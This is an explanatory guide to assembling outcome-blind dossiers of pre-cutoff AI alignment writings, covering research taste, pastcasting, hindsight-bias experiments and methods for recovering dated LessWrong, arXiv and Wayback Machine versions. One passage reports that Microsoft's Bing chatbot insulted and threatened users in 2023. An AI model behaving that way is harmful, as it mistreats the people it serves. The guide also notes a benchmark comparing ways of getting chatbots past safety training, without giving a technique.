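# Building outcome-blind historical dossiers from dated AI alignment writings

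## What is an outcome-blind dossier, and what is it for?

An outcome-blind dossier is a packet of writings about one research idea, all from before a chosen date, meant for someone who does not know how the idea turned out. That person reads the packet, judges the idea in writing, and only then learns what happened. Researchers can use dossiers to practise judging ideas, and to test their judgement, without spending months on each idea.

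Suppose a colleague gives a doctoral student a folder of five documents about a proposal to train one AI model to find mistakes in another model's answers. The folder contains the blog post that made the proposal, two long critical comments, a short paper with some first experiments, and an old copy of a company's web page about its plans for the method. Nothing in it is later than 30 June 2020, and the colleague also holds a sealed envelope.

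The student spends an evening on the folder and writes a page. The student judges that the idea deserves six months of someone's time, and gives a 70% chance that by the end of 2022 a published follow-up will show it beating the obvious simpler alternative, which is to ask the first model to check its own work. The student also notes that the early experiments used very easy questions, but concludes that this probably doesn't matter. Then the student signs and dates the page and opens the envelope. In this invented case, a follow-up appeared in late 2021, and on harder questions the method did no better than self-checking. The forecast was wrong, but it is more useful for the student to learn that they had noticed the problem that made the idea fail and dismissed it.

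The colleague is the *preparer*, who knows the outcome and assembles the packet, and the student is the *reader*. The packet may contain nothing from after the *cutoff date*, here 30 June 2020. The envelope contains the *outcome sheet*, the preparer's statement of what happened, with its sources. The signed page is the *committed verdict*, which the reader fixes before opening the outcome sheet. *Leakage* is information from after the cutoff date that reaches the reader, openly or by inference. *Redaction* means removing or masking the parts of a document that would reveal later events.

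The documents come from AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they don't. The field suits this exercise because so much of its work happened in public and is dated. LessWrong is a discussion site where researchers and amateurs post ideas, often half-formed, and argue about them in the comments. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site only for alignment work. Researchers put their papers on arXiv, a free online repository, usually before peer review, and arXiv keeps each dated version. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, so people can often read the earlier version of a page that its owner has since rewritten or deleted.

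### Few verdicts a year

Researchers call the relevant skill *research taste*. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Research Taste* defines it as the intuition that "guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". People can usually tell when a senior colleague has it, but acquiring it is harder, mostly because feedback is scarce.

*Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a short note by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, discusses this problem. Olah uses "taste" to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. Finding out whether an idea was good usually means carrying it out, which often takes months, so researchers get feedback on their taste only a few times a year. A researcher who completed three projects a year would get feedback thirty times in a decade, and the field would have changed since the earliest projects.

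Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, reaches the same diagnosis in a series of posts beginning with *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a network in training, which starts out poor and needs many varied examples to improve. A researcher can sometimes learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months to learn whether the whole project was a good idea. Nanda therefore suggests finding more examples and learning more from each one.

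The two differ slightly on what taste covers. Nanda counts every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result to pursue and which experiment would convince anyone, not just the initial choice of problem. The wider definition suits dossiers better because a dossier can end partway through a project as well as before it starts, and the reader then has to judge the next step with some results already known.

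### The substitutes that researchers already use

Olah accepts that any quick substitute for running the experiment will give worse feedback, and bets that having orders of magnitude more of it will make up for the noise. The note offers five exercises:

- Write a list of research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements after some reflection.
- Watch for other people trying ideas you once had, and compare their results with what you expected.
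- Interview the researchers around you about how they pick problems.
- Read books on the history of science, and ask why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
- Examine your own taste and your community's, including where both went wrong in the last few years.

Olah is modest about all this, calling it a rough note and reporting only an impression that such things have helped.

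The mentor exercise is the fastest of these, since a mentor can get through a list of ideas in an hour. Nanda also relies heavily on mentors and adds a step that applies directly to dossiers, in which the researcher predicts the mentor's answer and reasoning before asking. When the answer differs from the prediction, the researcher has found something specific to learn.

A mentor's rating is still one person's guess, though, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often such guesses agree. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals that an AI model had drafted. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. After discussion, and counting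 only preferences that the researchers called strong, the estimate was 68%. Agreement could well be higher on a more varied set of ideas, because proposals written to answer the same question may be unusually hard to tell apart. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but some was about how well a technique would work, which can only be settled by running the experiment.

Olah's note reprints a comment from the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy that expresses a more personal version of the same doubt. Szegedy says that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of respected mentors, and most of his good work came from ideas that people had initially dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because we rarely hear from people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere.

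Published papers let people test their judgment of an idea against results instead of anyone's opinion. Nanda suggests reading papers actively, by predicting the methods, results and limitations before looking at them. Someone might stop after the introduction, write down the experiment they would run and what they expect it to show, and then read on to compare their prediction with the actual result. This takes about an hour. Nanda acknowledges that publication bias limits the exercise. Failed ideas tend not to become papers, so a person who trains only on papers sees few of the failures that good taste should help them recognize. The introduction is also a poor guide to what people could know beforehand, because it was written after the results were known.

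History of science has the opposite strengths. It includes the dead ends, and it covers decades, long enough to see which directions mattered. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *How to do research* that people develop taste over time by watching which ideas prosper and which are forgotten. A history book offers a similar experience in a few evenings. But it also reveals the outcomes, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

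Neither Olah nor Nanda describes an outcome-blind dossier. The method combines the historical case from one's list with the habit of predicting before looking from the other's. It also takes two things from forecasting that both lists lack: an enforced cutoff date and a verdict that the reader cannot quietly revise.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) describes a similar exercise for AI systems. A system reads detailed summaries of two competing ideas, such as two methods of getting a chatbot past its safety training, and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. The prediction is checked against experiments that people ran. On 35 unpublished ideas, which the system could not have seen before, it was right 63.6% of the time. As with the dossier, the reader makes a judgment before seeing the result. The exercise is much narrower, though, because a summary replaces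 the documents of the time and the only outcome is which idea scores better on benchmarks.

### Pastcasting

The closest existing practice for people is *pastcasting*, in which they forecast the answers to questions that have already resolved, using only information from before the resolution. It began, at least in this community, as a home-made trick. *Calibration Practice*, a LessWrong post, explains how to do it on Metaculus, a website where people assign probabilities to future events. The user filters for resolved questions and hides the column of answers with a few lines of browser styling. Fewer questions were usable than the author had first thought, but there were enough for a good exercise.

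In August 2022 Sage, a small organisation that makes forecasting tools, built a dedicated site for pastcasting. The announcement, *Introducing Pastcasting*, begins with the drawbacks of other ways to practise forecasting. On ordinary forecasting platforms, people wait a long time for results, and the questions that resolve quickly often feel less important. Quizzes that train people to attach sensible probabilities to trivia are fast, but they leave out most of what forecasters do, such as finding a base rate, extrapolating a trend or deciding which news source to trust.

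A player on the site gets a question from Metaculus or Good Judgment Open, a similar platform, and a past *vantage date*. The player researches the question with a search engine that returns only results from before that date. Because web pages change after publication, the site runs the results through the Internet Archive to find older copies. This is slow, and some players skip it and accept the risk of leakage. A button lets players skip questions they already know the answer to, and the site gradually shows widely known questions less often. Nothing stops players from cheating, so the makers rely on honesty and recommend the site for training and for games among people who trust each other.

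Players immediately receive a score comparing their forecast with the one the crowd made at the time. The simplest such score is the natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened, minus the natural logarithm of the crowd's probability. If the crowd said 60% and the player said 80%, the player gains about 0.29 if the event occurred and loses about 0.69 if it didn't. Copying the crowd scores zero. The rule is *strictly proper*, meaning that players do best on average by stating their true beliefs.

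Since then, pastcasting has become a standard way to test AI forecasters. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes the company's benchmark of 1,907 resolved questions, each with its own frozen collection of tens of thousands of web pages. A benchmark run costs about $2,000 and shows within hours whether a change to the company's system helped, whereas live tournaments give only a few noisy results a year. FutureSearch also reports that rankings from pastcasting track those from live questions, and argues that the same approach should suit other work, including research, whose quality becomes clear only much later.

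Research ideas are harder to prepare than forecasting questions, whose outcomes a platform has already settled. An idea can fail at what it set out to do and still lead to useful work, so the preparer has to decide what counts as the outcome and defend that choice with sources. There is also no stock of ready-made questions, so someone has to build each dossier by hand, and the numbers will stay small. FutureSearch puts little weight on comparisons between forecasters that rest on a few dozen questions, and a reader who completes twenty dossiers in a year should treat their average score with the same caution. Most of the learning has to come from the written reasons, as it did for the student who dismissed the right worry.

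### The steps in order

1. The preparer picks a research idea whose fate is by now reasonably clear and which the reader probably does not know.
2. The preparer sets a cutoff date at a moment when informed people could still disagree about the idea.
3. The preparer writes the outcome sheet, with sources, and seals it.
4. The preparer collects what people had written about the idea by the cutoff date, sceptics included, in the wording of the time.
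5. The preparer checks every document for leakage and redacts whatever would give later events away.
6. The reader looks at the topic and hands the packet back if they already know how the story ends.
7. The reader studies the packet, without searching outside it, and writes a dated verdict with probabilities and reasons.
8. The reader gives the preparer a copy of the verdict, and only then do they open the outcome sheet.
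9. Together they score the probabilities against what happened.
10. The reader goes back over the reasons, marks which ones held up, and keeps the page to compare with the next case.

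## Why not reread old posts and ignore what happened next?

Hindsight bias makes it hard for someone who already knows how an idea turned out to reread the original post, put the outcome out of mind, and judge what they would have thought at the time. If this worked, it would take far less work than a dossier, which needs two people and a good deal of preparation, and every well-known idea in the field could be used for practice. Psychologists have studied hindsight bias for fifty years, and the materials of the first experiments were, in effect, very small dossiers.

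### A war in Nepal

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words describing an event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave, and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. British troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. Fischhoff wanted events familiar enough for students to judge sensibly but obscure enough that nobody would know the ending. A preparer looks for the same kind of event.

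Each passage came with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff split the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of them read a false ending. Everyone then gave the four outcomes probabilities adding up to 100% and rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered to the result.

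These are the average answers for the war, from groups of twenty students:

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran two of the four events twice, with different classes, which made 24 comparisons of this kind. The probability rose in all 24, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. The four probabilities add up to 100%, so they average 25%, and the average rise was from 25% to about 36%. A chapter on biases in judging intelligence reports (CIA, 1999) overstates this as a doubling of the probability, but Fischhoff's figure of roughly two was for the odds.

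Only 2.1% of Fischhoff's students gave the ending they had read a probability of 100%, and most still saw how things could have gone differently. A researcher rereading an old post may feel the same and take it as a sign of having kept an open mind, but the students' estimates shifted despite similar open-mindedness.

The ending also changed how important students thought each fact was. In one class, students who had read no ending rated the importance of the officers' hard-won caution at 4.28 out of 7. The rating was 5.78 among students who had read that the British won and 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Other shifts make less sense. For example, students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave less weight to the Gurkhas' courage and favourable terrain (4.11) than students who had read no ending (5.50). With about sixteen people in a group, some of this must be noise,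 but the ratings depended on the ending in every version of the experiment.

This matters more for research taste than the shift in probabilities does. The student in the invented case above noticed the problem that later made the idea fail, but dismissed it. A colleague who reread the same folder knowing the result would probably find that problem the most important thing in it, and wonder how anyone could have dismissed it. Fischhoff also asked some of the students how much they had relied on the passage and how much on outside knowledge. Those who did not know the ending said they relied more on the passage. A dossier needs readers who do the same, because they are meant to weigh the documents in it.

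### Trying not to know

Fischhoff's second experiment tested almost exactly this approach of trying to ignore a known outcome. Eighty students read the same passages, each with an ending attached, and answered as they would have if they had not known what happened. Most could not do it. Reading an ending still raised the probability students gave it in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. This was slightly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment, but the difference could easily be chance. Their ratings of the facts shifted too. Students who were trying to ignore a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution anyway.

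The war in Nepal, the best-known of the passages, hardly showed the effect in this second experiment. The LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* retells this example, though it credits the experiment to a different paper. Students who tried to ignore a reported British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, against 29.4% from students who had read no ending. Students rated two of the other three endings slightly less likely when told they had happened than when given no ending. The Atlanta and therapy passages produced nearly all of the average effect. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, which is plausible with fifteen to twenty people per group, but the Nepal passage is still weak evidence on whether readers can ignore an outcome they know.

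In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending overestimated the others' foresight in 14 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 8.7 points. A preparer who knows that an idea failed is in the same position, and will tend to think that the packet makes failure look likely. The preparer may then reject a good case as too easy, or think a reader careless for missing something that was never clear.

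Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that when people hear an outcome, they immediately fit it into everything else they know about the event, so naturally that they don't notice. They may also reason backwards from the result. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost.

### Remembering one's own forecast

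A researcher who was there at the time might rely on memory instead of reconstructing what they thought. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how far people can trust such memories. In 1972 they asked Israeli students for the probability of fifteen possible results of President Nixon's trip to China, such as his meeting Mao at least once, and fifteen of his trip to the Soviet Union, such as an agreement on a joint US-Soviet space programme. Some time after each trip, they asked the same students, without warning, to write down the probabilities they had originally given. Then they asked which of the events the students believed had happened.

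For events the students believed had happened, about three quarters of them mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The proportion was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance. The bias may therefore be weaker for ideas that quietly came to nothing than for ideas that visibly worked, though one pair of state visits is weak evidence for that.

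Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines through the median answers. On those lines, a student who had given an event a 20% chance later remembered giving it about 61% if they believed it had happened, and about 20% if they believed it had not. The gap is large, but the exact figures are unreliable because some medians come from five or fewer answers and only about half of the original students came to the second session.

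The students forgot that they had been surprised. Their original forecasts were fairly accurate except for unlikely events. The students reported that 10% of the events they had called impossible took place, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But almost none of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of someone who gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen, and remembers having said 50%. That person may resolve to prepare better for 50% events, and so be surprised by the next 30% one.

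Making a forecast did not keep students from misremembering it. Fischhoff and Beyth also tested students who had made no forecasts and only reconstructed afterwards what they would have said. These students showed the bias about as often as those who had given numerical forecasts. So a reader who forms a view, or even tells it to a colleague, still has to write it down and check the written version later.

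### Replications

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the second experiment, in which people try to ignore the ending. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), followed the original closely with 890 participants. It found an effect of d = 0.60, meaning that the average answers with and without an ending differed by 0.6 of a standard deviation. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025) also tried to repeat the experiment directly, with 431 Brazilians and a plan registered in advance, and found no significant difference. The other failure is Pinto (2024).

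The two failures probably come from the same study, because both teams looked for a link between hindsight bias and symptoms of depression and reported their main result in almost the same words. If so, there is one study on each side.

Small samples are not a good explanation for the disagreement. If Seda and colleagues divided 431 people evenly among Fischhoff's five conditions, each group had about 86 members, enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Chen's sample about 97% of the time. Translation is not an obvious cause either, because Fischhoff's own students took the second experiment in Hebrew. The populations may differ, or the choice of passage may matter a good deal, as it did for Fischhoff. In an exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons, Seda and colleagues did find a small effect in the usual direction, d = 0.12. However, that estimate is oddly close to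 the bottom of its printed interval, 0.07 to 0.37, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

Studies in the wider literature suggest that hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average of d = 0.39. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35. Of the 95 studies in the later analysis, 83 were published, so the true average is lower if journals preferred positive results.

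Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that the size of the effect depends on how familiar people are with the task, and that quiz questions from almanacs can make it unusually large. This weakens some of the evidence in the CIA's chapter, which relies partly on an almanac experiment. On 19 of that experiment's 25 questions, people who saw the correct answers overestimated what they would have known without them.

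In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had people read descriptions of scientific experiments, which are closer to dossiers than wars or quizzes are. Some people saw the results, while others only imagined them. Those who saw the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if the experiment were repeated. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues successfully replicated this with 608 people, finding an effect size of d = 0.40.

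None of this shows how large the bias is for an alignment researcher rereading a long comment thread in their own field. It could be smaller than in students who spent half an hour on a questionnaire. The CIA's chapter reports that experts show the same pattern as students, but its author's test of intelligence analysts was small and the results were not clear-cut. If Seda and colleagues are right, rereading with good intentions would distort people's estimates less than psychologists have thought. Rereading would still be poor practice, because someone who already knows the outcome can't find out how often they would have predicted it wrongly.

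### Learning from the outcome

A good objection to calling any of this a bias is that outcomes are evidence. If a method fails, that is a reason to think it was always more likely to fail than it had seemed, and a researcher who did not revise their opinion would be making a mistake.

Fischhoff and Beyth accept this and illustrate it with an urn that contains red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The first four draws give two red and two blue, so the chance of blue on the fifth looks like 50%. The fifth ball is blue, so the estimate should go up. If every proportion was equally plausible at the start, the probability that the next ball is blue after *b* blue balls in *n* draws is (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 3/6, or 50%, before the fifth draw and 4/7, or about 57%, after it.

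Fischhoff makes the same point about Nepal. A historian who knew of four indistinguishable wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, could reasonably raise the odds of a Gurkha victory after learning that they had won another. The news might also legitimately change which facts seemed important, for instance by showing how much the climate had hurt the British. Nobody can prove what the right probability was for a war that happened only once, so the first experiment alone does not show that anyone made a mistake.

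The second and third experiments avoid this difficulty by asking what people say when they do not know the outcome. Fischhoff had measured this, so the students' answers could be checked, whereas there may be no way to check how likely an outcome really was. Students who knew an ending misjudged what people say without that knowledge, though there are doubts about replication. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff defines the bias as a failure to realise how far seeing an event has changed one's view of the world. The change itself may be sensible.

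More recent experiments suggest that sensible learning and hindsight bias come from the same process. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), in which people estimated the populations of countries and then learned some of the true figures. Their memories of their earlier estimates drifted towards the truth, even when the figures they had learned were for other countries. Their estimates for new countries also improved.

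Researchers' past judgments matter for assessing their research taste, even if their present views are right. They will judge the next idea without knowing how it turns out, so they need to know how well they judge without that knowledge. Fischhoff and Beyth also doubt, in a footnote, that being right now is enough. They suspect that people generally have to notice a mistake to learn from it, and that views formed in hindsight tend to be inaccurate too.

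### Remedies

Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to help much. According to the CIA's chapter, psychologists told one group of participants about the bias and the results of earlier experiments, then asked them to compensate for it, but they could not. The chapter recommends asking instead, "If the opposite had happened, would I have been surprised?" Slovic and Fischhoff had tried something similar, asking people who knew an experiment's result to explain how it could have come out the other way, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful account, noting that such techniques have worked in various fields.

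The result hardest to square with the case for dossiers concerns preregistration, where researchers record their questions and analysis plan before seeing any results. Its advocates have said that it guards against hindsight bias, much as committing to a verdict in advance should. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, tested this on 351 people presenting posters at scientific conferences. Whether presenters had preregistered their study was almost uncorrelated (−0.01) with how expected they said its results were. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes the team as saying they were surprised at first. They now suspect that psychologists, themselves included, have overestimated how general the bias is.

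The presenters reported how expected their results felt, and Blank and colleagues did not compare these reports with forecasts made before the data came in. People who preregister may also run different kinds of study from people who don't. Taken at face value, though, the finding fits the one about Nixon's trips. Recording a prediction doesn't seem to change how obvious the result feels later, but it lets anyone who looks at the record check that feeling against the prediction.

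### Rules for the packet

Several rules follow for anyone building a dossier:

- A reader with even a vague memory that the idea "didn't really go anywhere" hands the packet back, however sincerely they promise to set it aside.
- The preparer takes whole posts and whole comment threads, by a rule fixed in advance. Picking out the passages that seem important won't do, because knowing the outcome changes which passages seem important.
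- The preparer adds no summary or introduction to the documents, even one that leaves out the ending. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on how hindsight bias spreads through writing, found that biased authors produce more distorted articles, and that reading one can increase the reader's own bias.
- Before sealing the packet, the preparer asks whether the same selection would have looked fair if the idea had gone the other way. This is only a partial remedy, but the preparer cannot be blind to the outcome and has no better one.
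- To find out whether a case is too easy, the preparer tries the packet on a second person who does not know the outcome, and does not rely on their own sense of how obvious it was.
- Among the reasons in the verdict, the reader notes which facts carried the most weight, since knowing the outcome distorts that as well as the probabilities.

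## Which writings show what was knowable on a given date, and how are they recovered?

### Four senses of "knowable"

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The company said only that it ran on a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. Within days users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger collected several in a post on LessWrong. Commenting on the post, the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that the model was GPT-4, rushed out without the training on human feedback that ChatGPT had received. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using it. OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, so its staff and some outside testers had known for months what it could do.

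Suppose someone builds a dossier on why the chatbot misbehaved, with a cutoff date of 28 February 2023. What was knowable by then depends on the sense of the word:

- **Published.** Anyone could read Microsoft's announcement and the users' conversations.
- **Findable by a diligent outsider.** Branwen's guess was public too, but only people who followed LessWrong's comment threads were likely to see it.
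- **Known privately.** OpenAI, Microsoft and the testers knew which model it was.
- **Inferable.** An outsider could work out the likely answer from the announcement and the chatbot's behaviour, as Branwen did.

A packet can show what people had published by a given date, and roughly what a diligent outsider could have found. Drawing inferences from that material is the reader's job, and a preparer who supplies them spoils the exercise. Private knowledge is mostly out of reach because evidence of it tends to appear later, for instance in a paper's note that its experiments ran a year before publication. That evidence belongs on the outcome sheet, where it makes the comparison between the reader and the original researchers fairer. A lab researcher who looked bold in 2022 may have seen unpublished results, so being less confident on the public evidence doesn't show that a reader has worse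 taste.

The preparer searches with hindsight and can misjudge what was findable at the time. Branwen's comment is easy to find now that people know the guess about GPT-4 was right. A packet that included it but left out the other guesses in the thread would make the answer look obvious. One workable test is to admit a document only if another document from before the cutoff links to it, or if it appeared somewhere people in the field routinely looked, such as LessWrong's front page or arXiv's daily listings.

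Terms also change over time. The phrase "inner alignment", for the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the goal it was trained on, spread after a paper on learned optimisation in June 2019. A search for it will miss earlier discussions of much the same worry under the name "optimization daemons". The preparer should collect the period's terms from a few early documents before searching for the rest.

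### Forum posts

The date on a LessWrong post shows when it appeared on LessWrong. If the author copied it from a personal blog, the original may be older. Authors can also rewrite a post years later without changing the date, and many do so in good faith to fix a mistake or add a link to newer work. The current text can therefore differ from what readers saw on that date.

LessWrong keeps earlier versions of posts but shows readers few of them. The site's developers first built the revision system for the re-edited versions of Eliezer Yudkowsky's early essays, where a small icon next to the date opens the older texts. Administrators can also mark a new version of another post as a major revision, and the post's major revisions then appear on its page. For ordinary posts, readers see only the current text. A member of the site's team has offered to open the history of particular posts on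 request, and it is worth asking when the whole case depends on one document.

Programs can also read the site, using addresses that return plain text. LessWrong published these addresses in a 2026 guide for AI agents and still listed them in September, and anyone can use them. One address returns a post and another returns its comments, which the option `sort=old` lists from the oldest. The guide has no address for earlier revisions and no option to filter comments by date.

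The site also accepts queries in GraphQL, a language for specifying the exact fields to return. A 2018 tutorial, *graphql tutorial for lesswrong and effective altruism forum*, shows how to request a post's title, author and `postedAt` field, which holds the time of publication. Some of its queries are probably out of date. In December 2025, a listing of the forum software's query types on Docs.rs, a site for programmers' documentation, included single revisions, lists of revisions and the differences between them. The listing doesn't cover permissions, so the server may reject these queries, but trying them takes a few minutes.

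Posts written from now on may leave a fuller record of their revisions. The early 2026 announcement *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* says the editor periodically saves the state of a post, though it doesn't promise readers access to those copies. Existing posts stay on the old editor.

If the site's own records don't help, there are a few other places to look:

- The Wayback Machine may have captures of the post. LessWrong moved to new software in 2017 and 2018, so for older posts the preparer should also try the address that people used at the time.
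- GreaterWrong is an independent, lighter front end for the same forum. It draws on LessWrong's data, so its live pages normally show the current text. But the Wayback Machine captures GreaterWrong's pages separately, sometimes on more useful dates, and its archive pages let a preparer browse posts by year, month and day.
- People who subscribed by email or through a feed reader may still have the text as it went out.
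- Commenters often quote the sentence they are answering. If a quotation from 2019 differs from the post as it stands, someone has edited the post, and the quotation shows the old wording.

### Comment threads

Comments are easier to handle than posts because each has its own date. The preparer sorts them from oldest to newest and keeps everything up to the cutoff. A late reply can sit below an early comment, so the preparer has to check every date in the thread. According to the GraphQL tutorial, the site accepts only certain preset selections, so the simplest method is to download the whole thread and filter it afterwards.

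A commenter can also edit an old comment, and readers have no general way to recover the original wording. Most edits are small, but before including a comment that seems remarkably far-sighted, the preparer should look for a capture from around the time it was posted.

For posts that appear on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the preparer should use the LessWrong thread, because the Alignment Forum mainly shows comments by its own members and much of the scepticism may have come from other people. Some technical discussion from 2015 to 2018 took place on a predecessor of the Alignment Forum, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Many of those posts are now on the Alignment Forum, but links from the period lead to the old site.

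### Papers and their versions

Papers on arXiv are easier to date than other documents, because each has a submission history with the day and time of every version. A paper's address without a version number leads to the newest version. Adding `v1` or `v2` to the end leads to that particular version.

A packet should use the latest version of a paper dated on or before the cutoff, which is often not the first. *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 proposal to have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, has versions from May and October. A packet with an August cutoff needs the May version, and one with a December cutoff needs the October version. The preparer should take the abstract from the same version as the paper, since authors revise abstracts too.

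The date in the history is the submission date, and readers usually see the paper a day or more later. The delay rarely matters unless the cutoff falls in the same week. A more serious problem is that colleagues passed around drafts of many alignment papers for months before submission. Acknowledgements that thank people for comments on a draft show who knew the result early, and the preparer can note this on the outcome sheet.

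A PDF on a lab's website is less reliable because the lab can replace the file without changing its address. If the same paper is on arXiv, the preparer should use that copy. GitHub repositories also keep a history of changes, so a preparer can usually recover a project's description as it stood on a given day.

### Lab pages

AI labs correct posts, update plans, replace charts and redesign their sites, but they rarely publish a version history for their blogs. OpenAI's posts have moved between several sections of its website, and DeepMind's site moved to a different domain. An old link may lead to a new page or a general landing page, or no longer work.

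Such changes are common across the web. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) examined links from scholarly papers to ordinary web pages, such as project sites and blogs, and found that the content had changed since it was cited for over 75% of the references. The figure doesn't show how many of the changes would matter to a reader, but it is a good reason not to assume that a live page is unchanged because it looks old.

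The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is the main remedy, and its coverage is good but incomplete. An analysis by one of its data scientists, the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), checked a large sample of web addresses. Out of every hundred, these were the results:

| | In the Wayback Machine | Not in the Wayback Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Still on the live web | 56 | 18 |
| Gone from the live web | 16 | 10 |

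The Wayback Machine thus had copies of about three fifths of the dead pages (16 of 26). An Internet Archive help page gives the figure as roughly 15% of vanished pages, but that seems to be a share of the whole sample, not of the dead pages. The share usable in a dossier may be lower than three fifths, because the analysis relied on server status codes without checking what the pages contained, and a packet needs a copy from the right period. However, the Wayback Machine probably covers well-known pages from AI labs better than the average web page.

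### Picking a capture

The Wayback Machine displays the captures of a page on a calendar. Each one has a fourteen-digit timestamp in its address, giving the year, month, day, hour, minute and second in Universal Time. For a cutoff of 30 June 2020, the preparer proceeds as follows:

1. Find the address that the page had in 2020. A forum post or newsletter from that year will often link to it.
2. Look for the last working capture with a timestamp no later than 20200630235959. If there are hundreds, the Archive's capture index can find it with the settings `to=20200630`, `filter=statuscode:200` and `limit=-1`.
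3. Open the capture and check the timestamp again. Web archives commonly serve the capture nearest to the requested date, as Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014) note in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, and the nearest one may be from July.
4. Open the first capture after the cutoff and compare the two texts. If they match, the page almost certainly had the same wording on the cutoff date.
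5. If they differ, use the earlier text and record the gap. The lab might have made the change before or after 30 June.

The preparer should repeat this for every linked page, because the date can shift with each click from one archived page to the next. Ainsworth and Nelson (2013) studied this problem in *Evaluating Sliding and Sticky Target Policies by Measuring Temporal Drift*. The title contrasts a target date that slides as the user browses with one that stays fixed, and a dossier needs the fixed one.

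### Pages with several dates

A single Wayback Machine capture can contain material from several years. A browser assembles a web page each time someone opens it, fetching the images, style sheets and scripts separately. The crawler that made the archive often fetched these files at different times, but the Wayback Machine shows them together under the main page's date.

Ainsworth and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast page from 9 December 2004. The page required 128 other files. Of those the archive had, the crawler fetched the earliest 1.8 months before the page and the latest 8.1 years after it. The archived page showed symbols for cloud and rain along with a satellite image of clear skies captured nine months later.

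A follow-up study, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2015), found that at most 38.7% of archived pages had parts that all existed at the same time, and at most 17.9% also had every part present. Using several web archives instead of one raised completeness by only 3.1 to 4.1% and made the parts' dates less consistent.

These figures overstate the problem for dossiers, because a missing style sheet counts against a page as much as a missing graph does, and the text is usually in the main file, which was captured on the labelled date. Charts, and text that a page's scripts fetch separately, may come from a different date. For example, if a lab posted a graph in May and replaced it in October under the same file name, a capture labelled June could show October's results.

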